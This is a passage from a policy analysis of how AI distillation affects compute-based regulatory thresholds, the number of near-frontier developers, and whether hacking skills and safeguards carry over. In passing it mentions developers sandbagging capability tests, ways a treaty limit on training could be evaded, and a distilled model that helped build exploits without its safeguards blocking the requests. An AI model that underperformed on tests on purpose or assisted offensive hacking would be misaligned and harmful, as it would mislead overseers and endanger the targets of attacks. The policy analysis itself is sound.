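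The statute is less clear about a company that fine-tunes a frontier model someone else trained. It defines a frontier developer as one that has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. A company that added only a little computing power could argue that it had not used the computing power that went into the original training. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to frontier developers whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, is above $500 million.

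New York's legislature originally passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with two definitions of a frontier model, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. The first covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. The second covered any model made by "applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model" if the compute cost exceeded $5 million. A distilled model that met the second definition was itself a frontier model, so the law could also have covered models distilled from it.

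In practice, the second definition would have missed most of the students described so far:

- The teacher had to be a frontier model, and R1, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, was far too small. DeepSeek's students and OpenThinker would therefore have been outside the definition.
- The cost had to exceed $5 million. At the rental price that Heim and Koessler used, that buys about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student comes to roughly $2.4 million even with Alibaba's pre-training included.
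- The duties fell only on developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. A company that did nothing but distil would have needed about twenty models at $5 million each.

The clause would have worked best on smaller models, such as OpenAI's mini models, from companies that already trained very large ones. It might also have covered a wealthy foreign developer that distilled an American frontier model and offered the result in New York, but it would have had very little effect on newcomers.

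Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended version removed the distillation clause and the cost thresholds, and adopted California's definition almost word for word. The amended version also replaced the $100 million spending test with California's revenue test. The changes were generally meant to match California's law. Cooley gives no separate reason for removing the distillation clause, which may have been dropped simply because California had no equivalent.

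The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives a new office in the state's financial regulator broad power to make rules, including further reporting requirements. The office could perhaps ask frontier developers which teacher models they used, but a distiller below the 10^26 FLOP threshold would not have to answer.

An executive order by President Biden also used 10^26 operations as a reporting threshold, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. When Cooley wrote in spring 2026, there was no federal law on frontier models, and the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws.

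### One student, three counts

The table shows the three counts for DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student. The first column of figures uses R1, its actual teacher. The second uses a hypothetical teacher the size of GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. All figures are in units of 10^24 FLOP, so the EU's threshold corresponds to 10 and California's to 100.

| Count | R1 as teacher | GPT-4-scale teacher |
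|---|---|---|
| Student-only | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Data-inclusive | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Teacher-inclusive | 7.5 | 24 |

For the hypothetical teacher, the figure that includes data generation assumes that the teacher uses ten times as many parameters per token as R1 and that the developer discards nine in ten answers. Even under these assumptions, generating the data would add only about 3 × 10^22 FLOP.

With R1 as the teacher, the student is below the EU's threshold on all three counts of its compute, and R1 itself is also below the threshold. With the larger teacher, the student exceeds the EU's threshold only when the count includes the teacher's training compute, and it is below California's threshold on all three counts.

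The student-only count is the easiest to calculate and check, because all the compute it includes was used either on computers the developer owns or rents, or to train a base model whose size is usually public. But it gives the same result for a distilled model as for an ordinary model of the same size and training length. A regulator could include the 32-billion-parameter student by lowering the threshold to 3 × 10^24 FLOP, but that would also include every other model trained at that scale, good or bad. Erben and colleagues project how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP on three dates up to August 2026, and their estimates range from 25 to 2,007. Nobody could say with much confidence how many more a lower threshold would add.

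Counting the compute used to generate this student's training data changes its total by much less than the error the European Commission allows. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure. For this student, 30% is about 10^24 FLOP, more than 50 times the upper limit for generating the data. To raise the student's total by 10%, R1 would have had to write about 4.7 trillion tokens, more than the highest estimate, given earlier, for everything Alibaba allegedly collected from Claude.

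Counting the compute used to generate the data matters more when a developer uses a teacher's text for most of pre-training. By the rules given earlier, generating the text takes more compute than training on it once if the teacher uses more than three times as many parameters per token as the student. If a 7-billion-parameter student trains on 10 trillion tokens generated by R1, training takes 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP and generating the text takes 7.4 × 10^23, so including the data nearly triples the total. The total is still only about a ninth of the EU's threshold.

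The **teacher-inclusive count** is the only one of the three that can move a model distilled with little compute over the threshold, but it is very hard to apply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the training compute of their leading models, so a distiller would have to guess the figure. Even full disclosure wouldn't solve the problem, according to Erben and colleagues, because nobody knows how to work out how much of a teacher's compute improved the student.

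Counting all of a teacher's compute whenever a student trains on some of its text would also put far too many models over the thresholds. Almost any model trained on recent web pages could exceed 10^25 FLOP, since such pages often contain model-written answers, as the pages DeepSeek trained on did. If Gemini took as much compute to train as Grok-3, s1 would exceed even California's threshold because it was trained on 1,000 Gemini answers. A consistent count would also have to include each model's own teachers, such as the earlier Qwen models that helped write the pre-training data for the student's base model.

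A regulator could instead count a share of the teacher's training compute toward each student, based on how much of the teacher's output the student used. Suppose R1 generates 100 trillion tokens over its lifetime. DeepSeek kept 4.3 billion of them to train its students, so their share of R1's training would be about 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP, less than R1 used to generate those tokens. This method would add almost nothing to the students' totals, whereas counting all of the teacher's training compute would cover nearly every developer.

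The "adjusted compute" described at the start is the amount a developer would have needed to reach the same performance from scratch. It is closer than actual compute to what regulators want to know. If distillation made the student's training three times as efficient, its adjusted compute would be about 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold. But the result depends on the test. On graduate-level science questions, the student scored only three points above DeepSeek-V3, which had almost the same pre-training compute, so the student's adjusted compute would be close to its actual compute. On competition maths it would be much higher. The regulator has to test the model before it can calculate adjusted compute, and could just as well base the rule on the test results.

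### Capability tests, revenue and spending

A capability threshold applies equally to distilled and ordinary models, because it doesn't depend on how a model gained its abilities. But Erben and colleagues see several problems with benchmarks. Scores vary with the wording of the prompt, most tests cover a narrow field, and a developer can make its model underperform on purpose (sandbagging). The developer also has to finish training before anyone can run the tests.

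Distilled models can also do much better on one test than their general ability would suggest. A threshold based only on maths scores would exaggerate how close DeepSeek's distilled models were to the frontier, while one based only on factual knowledge might miss them. Erben and colleagues suggest combining scores from a varied set of benchmarks. That would help, but regulators would still need separate tests for the skills that worry them most, such as finding security holes in software.

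The delay matters less for open-weight models than it may seem. A regulator needs to know a model's capabilities before the developer publishes the weights, and some time usually passes between the end of training and release. But the law has to require testing in that interval, and if it uses compute to decide who must test, the developer of a distilled model may be exempt.

Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators check compute reports by investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. This is meant to catch under-reporting, but it could also identify distilled models whose developers reported compute honestly. The regulator could then ask which teacher model the developer used and consider designation. The regulator would need the developer's cooperation or public benchmark results, so the check would often come after release.

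A revenue test is simple to apply, but California and New York use it only to decide which frontier developers have the heaviest duties, so their revenue tests can't bring in a company whose models are below the compute threshold. A stand-alone revenue test would cover large companies such as Alibaba and Xiaomi regardless of how they trained their models. It would miss university teams, non-profits and startups with little income, and would include many large companies that have no plans to build a near-frontier model.

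One advantage of a spending test for distillation is that a developer knows what it paid for a teacher's answers, even when it can't know how many operations the teacher used. But these amounts are small. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, the 4.3 billion tokens in DeepSeek's dataset would cost $43,000, or about 2% of the estimated cost of pre-training the base model.

Spending also gets harder to interpret over time because a dollar buys more compute each year. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate of about 1.35 times as much per year, so a fixed spending limit would allow about 2.5 times as much compute after three years. Regulators would also have to decide whether to count salaries and experiments. Including them would better reflect what a developer needs to get near the frontier, but companies could allocate these costs to stay under the limit.

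### The proposed treaty limits

A draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would set much lower thresholds, prohibiting training runs above 10^24 FLOP and fine-tuning or other later training above 10^23 FLOP. The institute is an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the race towards superintelligent AI.

The first limit would have blocked the pre-training of R1, of the base model for DeepSeek's largest Qwen student and, narrowly, of Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter base model. But the weights of all three are already public.

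The second limit would allow a lot of distillation into such a model. Fine-tuning DeepSeek's student model took at most a fortieth of the compute it allows. A developer could train a 32-billion-parameter model on about 520 billion tokens, more than 100 times the size of DeepSeek's dataset, before reaching 10^23 FLOP.

R1-Zero was trained by reinforcement learning without a teacher. If its chips ran at 30% of their rated speed, this would have taken about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly more than the treaty would allow. The limit on later training could therefore block a developer that improves its model independently but allow another to reach similar maths scores by copying an existing model's reasoning.

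Distillation also weakens the limit on new training runs. If Epoch AI's guess is right, a new model trained with 10^24 FLOP and a good teacher could perform like a model trained without a teacher on several times as much compute. It could still learn only from existing teachers, because the treaty would prevent anyone from training a larger one. To hold new models to what 10^24 FLOP can achieve without a teacher, governments would have to lower the limit or restrict the use of older, stronger models as teachers. They could restrict the use of closed models, but not of models whose weights are already public.

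## How many more developers could release a near-frontier model

Nobody keeps an official list of developers that could release a near-frontier model. A rough list can start with the developers that have the most compute and add those that have less but whose models still do well on tests.

### From five developers to fifteen

Epoch AI names OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta as the frontier developers with the most resources. They are also the only developers that have trained a model with at least a tenth of the compute used for xAI's Grok 4, the largest run in the table below at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Kumar and Manning's forecast also implied five or six developers near the top.

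| Developer | Model with an estimate | Training compute (10^24 FLOP) | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Weights of its best models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 4 | 500 | Yes | Yes | Closed |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | Yes | Yes | Closed |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 66 | Yes | No | Closed |
| Meta | Llama 4 Behemoth | 52 | Yes | No | Closed |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 50 | Yes | No | Closed |
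| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max | 15 | Yes | No | Closed |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling | 11 | Just | No | Published |
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro | 9.4 | **Missed** | No | Published |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 | **Missed** | No | Published |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | GLM-4.7 | 4.4 | **Missed**, except for older models | No | Published |
| Xiaomi | None | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Published |

Most of these figures are estimates by Epoch AI, which labels many of them speculative. The figures for Inkling and V4-Pro come from the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek V4*, reports that V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and was pre-trained on more than 32 trillion tokens, so pre-training took at least 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP. If later training added another 7%, V4-Pro is over the EU's threshold.

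For the leading companies, the estimates are out of date. OpenAI and Google have very probably passed 10^26 FLOP with newer models, though they may not have gone far beyond it. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI is the only company that some people credit with a training run of 10^27 FLOP, and calls the claim dubious.

Epoch AI's older list includes two Zhipu models from 2024 above 10^25 FLOP, so a count of developers that have ever passed the threshold would include Zhipu, even though its GLM-4.7 used much less compute. The same list includes the Saudi oil company Aramco, which is not a serious contender at the frontier. Epoch AI also found 22 models that it thought were probably below the threshold, but it couldn't rule out that they were above it.

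On these figures, a count with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP leaves out DeepSeek and Moonshot, and a threshold of 10^26 leaves out every developer known to publish the weights of its best models. The first well-known omission was DeepSeek-R1, which Epoch AI estimates took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Epoch's speculative estimate for OpenAI's o1, the reasoning model R1 was competing with, is 4 × 10^25. That estimate assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used little additional compute.

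The pattern continued with later models. The last column of this table gives each model's score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index.

| Model | Released | Training compute (10^24 FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 500 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 66 | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148.2 |

Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later, with about an eleventh of the training compute. It scored about the same as Grok 4 with less than a fiftieth of Grok 4's compute. The scores could be off by several points in either direction, but no plausible error would make training compute a good predictor of this ranking.

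Distillation is only one possible reason for the elevenfold difference in training compute between GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5. Training methods also improve for everyone, and estimates of how much this reduces the compute needed for a given ability range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. Over the time between the two models' releases, that comes to a factor of between 1.7 and 7. Moonshot would still have needed other savings to account for the rest of the difference, unless the estimate of GPT-5's compute is too high.

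The first table lists eleven developers. Kevin Xu, who visited most of China's leading AI laboratories in 2026, also mentions ByteDance, Tencent, MiniMax and StepFun in his newsletter, Interconnected. Adding them makes fifteen developers that could release a near-frontier model, compared with the five that have the most compute. This count is generous because some of the fifteen are much further from the frontier than others.

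Anthropic or the US government has accused seven of the ten additional developers of distilling American models, and an eighth, Thinking Machines, says it trained on Kimi's outputs. But all eight might have got near the frontier without distillation, a little later. Distillation could therefore account for between zero and eight of the additions. The lower end seems more likely, because most of these companies pre-train their own large models and have strong research teams.

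### What a distilling developer still needs

A teacher's answers are only part of what a newcomer would have to obtain. It would also need:

- **A strong base model.** It can download one and train it further. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Zhipu said that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all of its gains came from post-training, the stages after pre-training. Zhipu had released GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence, so an outsider could start from nearly the same point.
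- **Compute for experiments and reinforcement learning.** At MiniMax and Zhipu, final runs made up less than half of the spending on research compute, according to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.
- **Environments and graded tasks.** American laboratories buy these from specialist suppliers such as Scale and Mercor, which pay engineers and consultants to write and check them. Xu found no comparable industry in China. One team told him it had tried local suppliers and found their quality poor.
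- **Skilled staff.** Epoch AI puts junior researchers' pay at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. A big payroll isn't always necessary. A small group of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.

Distillation cuts the first two costs by less than it may seem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the final training run uses a fifth of a developer's research compute and that distillation cuts this run to a third of its size. Total research compute then falls by only about 13%. The saving would be larger if the teacher model's answers also replaced some experiments.

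Chips are available outside the five largest developers. Epoch AI estimates that the five together use less than half of the world's AI computing capacity. Export controls keep much, but not all, of the remainder from Chinese companies. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled into China through Malaysia.

### A few well-funded firms or many small teams

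A modest increase in the number of developers would come from companies that can already afford large training runs but have several times less compute than the leaders. A several-fold saving in compute could put them a few months behind the leaders instead of a year. Thinking Machines and most of the Chinese developers in the count are in this position. There can't be many more such companies, because each needs hundreds of researchers or a great deal of money, and usually both.

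The number of developers would grow much more if small teams could also release near-frontier models. The s1 and OpenThoughts teams spent very little, but their models were far from the frontier. The Reuters review of Chinese documents, published in The Straits Times, similarly found that companies and universities mostly used distillation to preserve selected skills in smaller models that cost less to run. Beijing encourages this as a way to bring AI into manufacturing.

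For some purposes, a model needs to be near the frontier in only one skill. An agreement to hold back models that are good at hacking would have to cover every team able to train that skill, including teams whose models are mediocre at everything else. Hacking is one of the fields in which a count of fifteen is most likely to be too low, because a program can check whether an attack worked, just as it can check results in maths and coding, where small student models have done best. A small team would still need a good base model, and the best ones to start from are published by a few large developers.

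### Which developers would lose most without access

Xu divides Chinese developers into independent laboratories, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Zhipu and StepFun, and those inside large technology companies, such as Alibaba, Xiaomi, ByteDance and Tencent. He thinks the independents distil because they are short of good data. Large companies can instead draw data from their other businesses, such as video at ByteDance and devices at Xiaomi. Cutting off access to American models would therefore hurt the independents most, though Xu expects the setback to be temporary. A data industry is low-margin and easy to enter, and he expects one to develop in China if laboratories will pay for it.

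About four months after Anthropic's first accusations, Xu could write in his essay that Anthropic had not caught any of the large companies. Anthropic has since attributed more exchanges to Alibaba than to all the other developers in its September report combined. Alibaba has plenty of its own data but evidently still wanted Claude's answers, so a shortage of data can't be the whole reason Chinese developers distil. Alibaba may still need those answers less than Moonshot does, since a rich company can buy many answers it could manage without.

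If Xu is right about which developers would suffer, cutting off access would affect open releases more than the number of developers affected suggests. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu are all independents that publish the weights of their best models, while Alibaba has recently kept its strongest models closed.

### The chance of at least one release

The earlier toy calculation assumed that each developer had the same independent chance of publishing a certain kind of model within a year. If that chance is 10%, the chance of at least one release from n developers is 1 − 0.9^n, which is 41% for five developers and 79% for fifteen. The 10% is only an illustration, and the formula's other assumptions are also doubtful. The table shows how changing these assumptions affects the result.

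| Assumption | 5 developers | 15 developers |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone independent, at 10% | 41% | 79% |
| Everyone at 2% in half of all years and at 18% in the other half | 36% | 61% |
| The first five at 2% and the other ten at 14% | 10% | 80% |
| One developer at 90% and the rest at 10% | 93% | 98% |

The second row represents shared conditions, such as a government that is sometimes strict and sometimes relaxed. Nine of the fifteen developers are Chinese and six are American, so two governments could influence all of them. In the extreme case, all the developers in each country would decide together, leaving only two independent decisions and a 19% chance of a release.

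The third row is closer to how these companies behave, because the five with the most compute keep their best models closed while most of the others publish theirs. In that row, adding ten developers raises the chance of a release by 70 percentage points, compared with 38 in the first row. The compute-based count's omissions therefore matter a lot, since the developers it leaves out are the ones most inclined to publish.

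Developers also change their minds about releasing weights. Meta used to champion open models but released Muse Spark through an API, while Baidu moved toward open models after DeepSeek published R1. In August, Zhipu held back the weights of GLM-5.3 while it did safety work, according to Abdullahi in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. By mid-October, Epoch AI was ranking GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model, so the delay lasted about two months at most.

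The last row shows why additional developers may hardly matter. If one company is almost certain to publish a near-frontier model, the others can raise the chance that someone does by only a few percentage points. That describes late 2026 fairly well, since Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu all publish regularly. If those three stopped, the number of other developers that could release one would matter much more.

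Releasing another model also adds little if equally capable models are already public. A model slightly worse than GLM-5.3 gives attackers almost nothing new, unless it is much cheaper to run or fits on smaller hardware. The n in the formula should therefore include only developers that could exceed the best open model at the skill in question. When a new ability first appears, only two or three companies may qualify. The number grows as others catch up, and distillation makes it grow faster.

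### How far open models trail

The lag between open and closed models indicates how quickly developers catch up. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January, compared with about three months in its October 2025 estimate. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Open models are further behind in cybersecurity. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. The two organisations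 use different tests, so the figures don't show that the gap widened after July.

The true lag may be longer than public tests suggest. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understated the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, which developers can't easily train for. On that basis, a four-month lag would be nearly eight months. But private tests may overstate the gap, according to the analysis, because the people who run them often use outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and those companies may serve a degraded version of the model.

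The difference can be small for practical work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) considers GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. Lambert, in Interconnects, expects open models to stay close in coding, where public data is plentiful and programs can check the results. In other areas, he expects them to be perpetually catching up, because the best closed models keep making new kinds of work possible.

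All of these figures describe the best open model at the time, and most developers that could release a model are further behind. Zhipu's GLM-5.1 reached GPT-5's score on the Capabilities Index in April 2026, eight months after GPT-5 came out. Inkling performed between Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 in July tests and was probably close to a year behind. Under a strict definition of "near-frontier", such as within six months of the frontier, far fewer than fifteen developers would qualify.

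### If the leaders stopped

A developer that distils depends on somebody else having built a better model. Epoch AI considers three ways for a company with little compute to keep up: inventing better methods, copying other companies' methods, or training on their models' outputs. The last two mainly help the company catch up, and only the first gives it a real chance of overtaking the leaders.

If the leaders agreed to stop training stronger models but kept selling their existing ones, followers could continue to distill from them. OpenAI took more than eight months to get from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, so followers moving at that pace would need about as long to close an 8-point gap. After that, distillation would no longer raise their scores much, because their models would be nearly as capable as the ones they were learning from. The best available models would be roughly as capable as before,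 but many more developers would have models at that level. An agreement that began with five companies might need to include ten or fifteen within a year or two.

A student model could become more capable than its teacher, though Xu says it never can. A developer can combine several teachers with different strengths and continue with its own reinforcement learning. GLM-5.3 improved on GLM-5.2 without any new pre-training, but nobody outside Zhipu knows how much of that improvement came from a teacher.

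The leaders could also make their models harder to learn from. According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic says its new defences cut the reasoning tokens extracted from Claude by a factor of 10 to 100, and it often bans accounts within two hours of a campaign starting. If every leading company achieved this, followers would have to rely on open models and data they had already collected. They would still improve, but the leaders would keep their lead for longer.

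### What else weakens a limit on training

A government-enforced halt would need a limit on training runs, and other developments could undermine it faster than distillation. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, examines a regime based on the proposed treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he works. Such a limit works only if dangerous models need large clusters of chips that inspectors can monitor, and if any model trained below the limit is safe. He describes four ways in which this could fail:

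- Developers learn to spread one large training run across many small clusters, each too small to attract attention.
- Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a dangerous model. This is the threefold to sixtyfold yearly improvement mentioned above.
- A new kind of AI needs far less training, or existing models become dangerous when people let them run for longer.
- Governments restrict research into these methods, but researchers move abroad or a state continues the work in secret.

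Barnett doesn't include distillation, but it belongs with better algorithms because it also lets developers get more capability from the same compute. Algorithmic gains accumulate year after year, though, while distillation reduces the compute a developer needs by roughly the same proportion each time.

Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^25 FLOP to train today and the limit is 10^24. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, developers could train the model within the limit after about two years and one month. If it falls sixtyfold each year, they could do so in less than seven months. Distillation that cuts the compute to a third would bring that date forward by a year in the slow case and by about three months in the fast one. This is a substantial loss of time, but even without distillation the limit would fail soon afterwards unless governments lowered it or stopped the research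 that reduces the compute needed.

The regime would also let people keep using existing models, because Barnett assumes they are not dangerous enough to restrict, so all of today's teacher models would remain available. He considers the release of a dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few chips can run it, and inspectors could hardly find every cluster that small.

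### Whether dangerous abilities carry over

The number of potential releasers is more worrying if distilled models are harmful. Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are, because it expects them to lose their safeguards, and that the risk multiplies if their developers publish the weights.

Dangerous skills may transfer poorly through distillation because a well-protected teacher refuses to write the working attacks a distiller would need. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested whether Kimi K3 could exploit 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. The longer lag in cybersecurity than in general ability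 is also consistent with this explanation. But Moonshot may have spent less effort on hacking skills, which would produce the same result.

GLM-5.3 is the main evidence against relying on this. Zhipu reported that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, higher than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, a test of turning vulnerabilities into working attacks, it ranked third among the models Zhipu tested, behind those two, according to *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026). *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic later warned that GLM-5.3 rivalled its restricted Mythos model at hacking.

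Epoch AI more cautiously estimates that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind, and its estimate doesn't depend on one developer's own tests. A model that far behind can still do damage. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks after Mozilla had published the code for the fixes but before it had sent the update to users. It succeeded for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

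It is unclear whether Zhipu got any of this ability from a teacher. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to extract cybersecurity skills from Fable and gave up. Zhipu calls the skills "emergent", meaning they appeared as the model got better at coding in general. If so, a teacher's refusal to answer questions about hacking would not have prevented them, because its answers to ordinary programming questions would have been enough.

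### Whether safeguards carry over

The independent evaluations support Anthropic's claim about missing safeguards for at least one model, Kimi K3. AISI and CAISI found that it helped develop exploits and run offensive operations without objecting, and that its safeguards did not block the requests.

They do not show that distillation was the cause. A student model learns to refuse only if its training data includes refusals, and a developer collecting useful answers would normally discard the refusals. So a distilled model probably loses its teacher's safeguards unless its developer adds new ones. But a developer that trained a model without a teacher would also have to add safeguards, and might not do so. Testing Anthropic's explanation would require comparing distilled models with similar undistilled ones, and nobody has a clean undistilled example to compare with the leading Chinese models.

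A developer's care over safeguards matters less if the model's weights are published. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* notes that the safeguards on such models are easy to bypass because nobody controls access. Such care still helps against casual misuse, since many people will use the model without modifying it.

Evaluators also disagree about how dangerous the current open models are. SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, thinks GLM-5.2 caught up with the frontier in capability but not in safety, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's hacking skills were probably the best of any open-weight model when it came out, but still well below those of the strongest closed American models.

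Defenders can use the same models. The AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a defence that stops one attack can then stop millions. Papadatos, a critic quoted alongside him, calls this overstated, because a criminal group can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

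There is little sign so far that ordinary people are worse off. In June and again in September, Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked American adults about cyber incidents and found no detectable increase. Such polls would miss attacks on companies and governments. In August, for example, the security company Dream described an automated attack on Taiwan's government in which the attackers used open-source AI agents.
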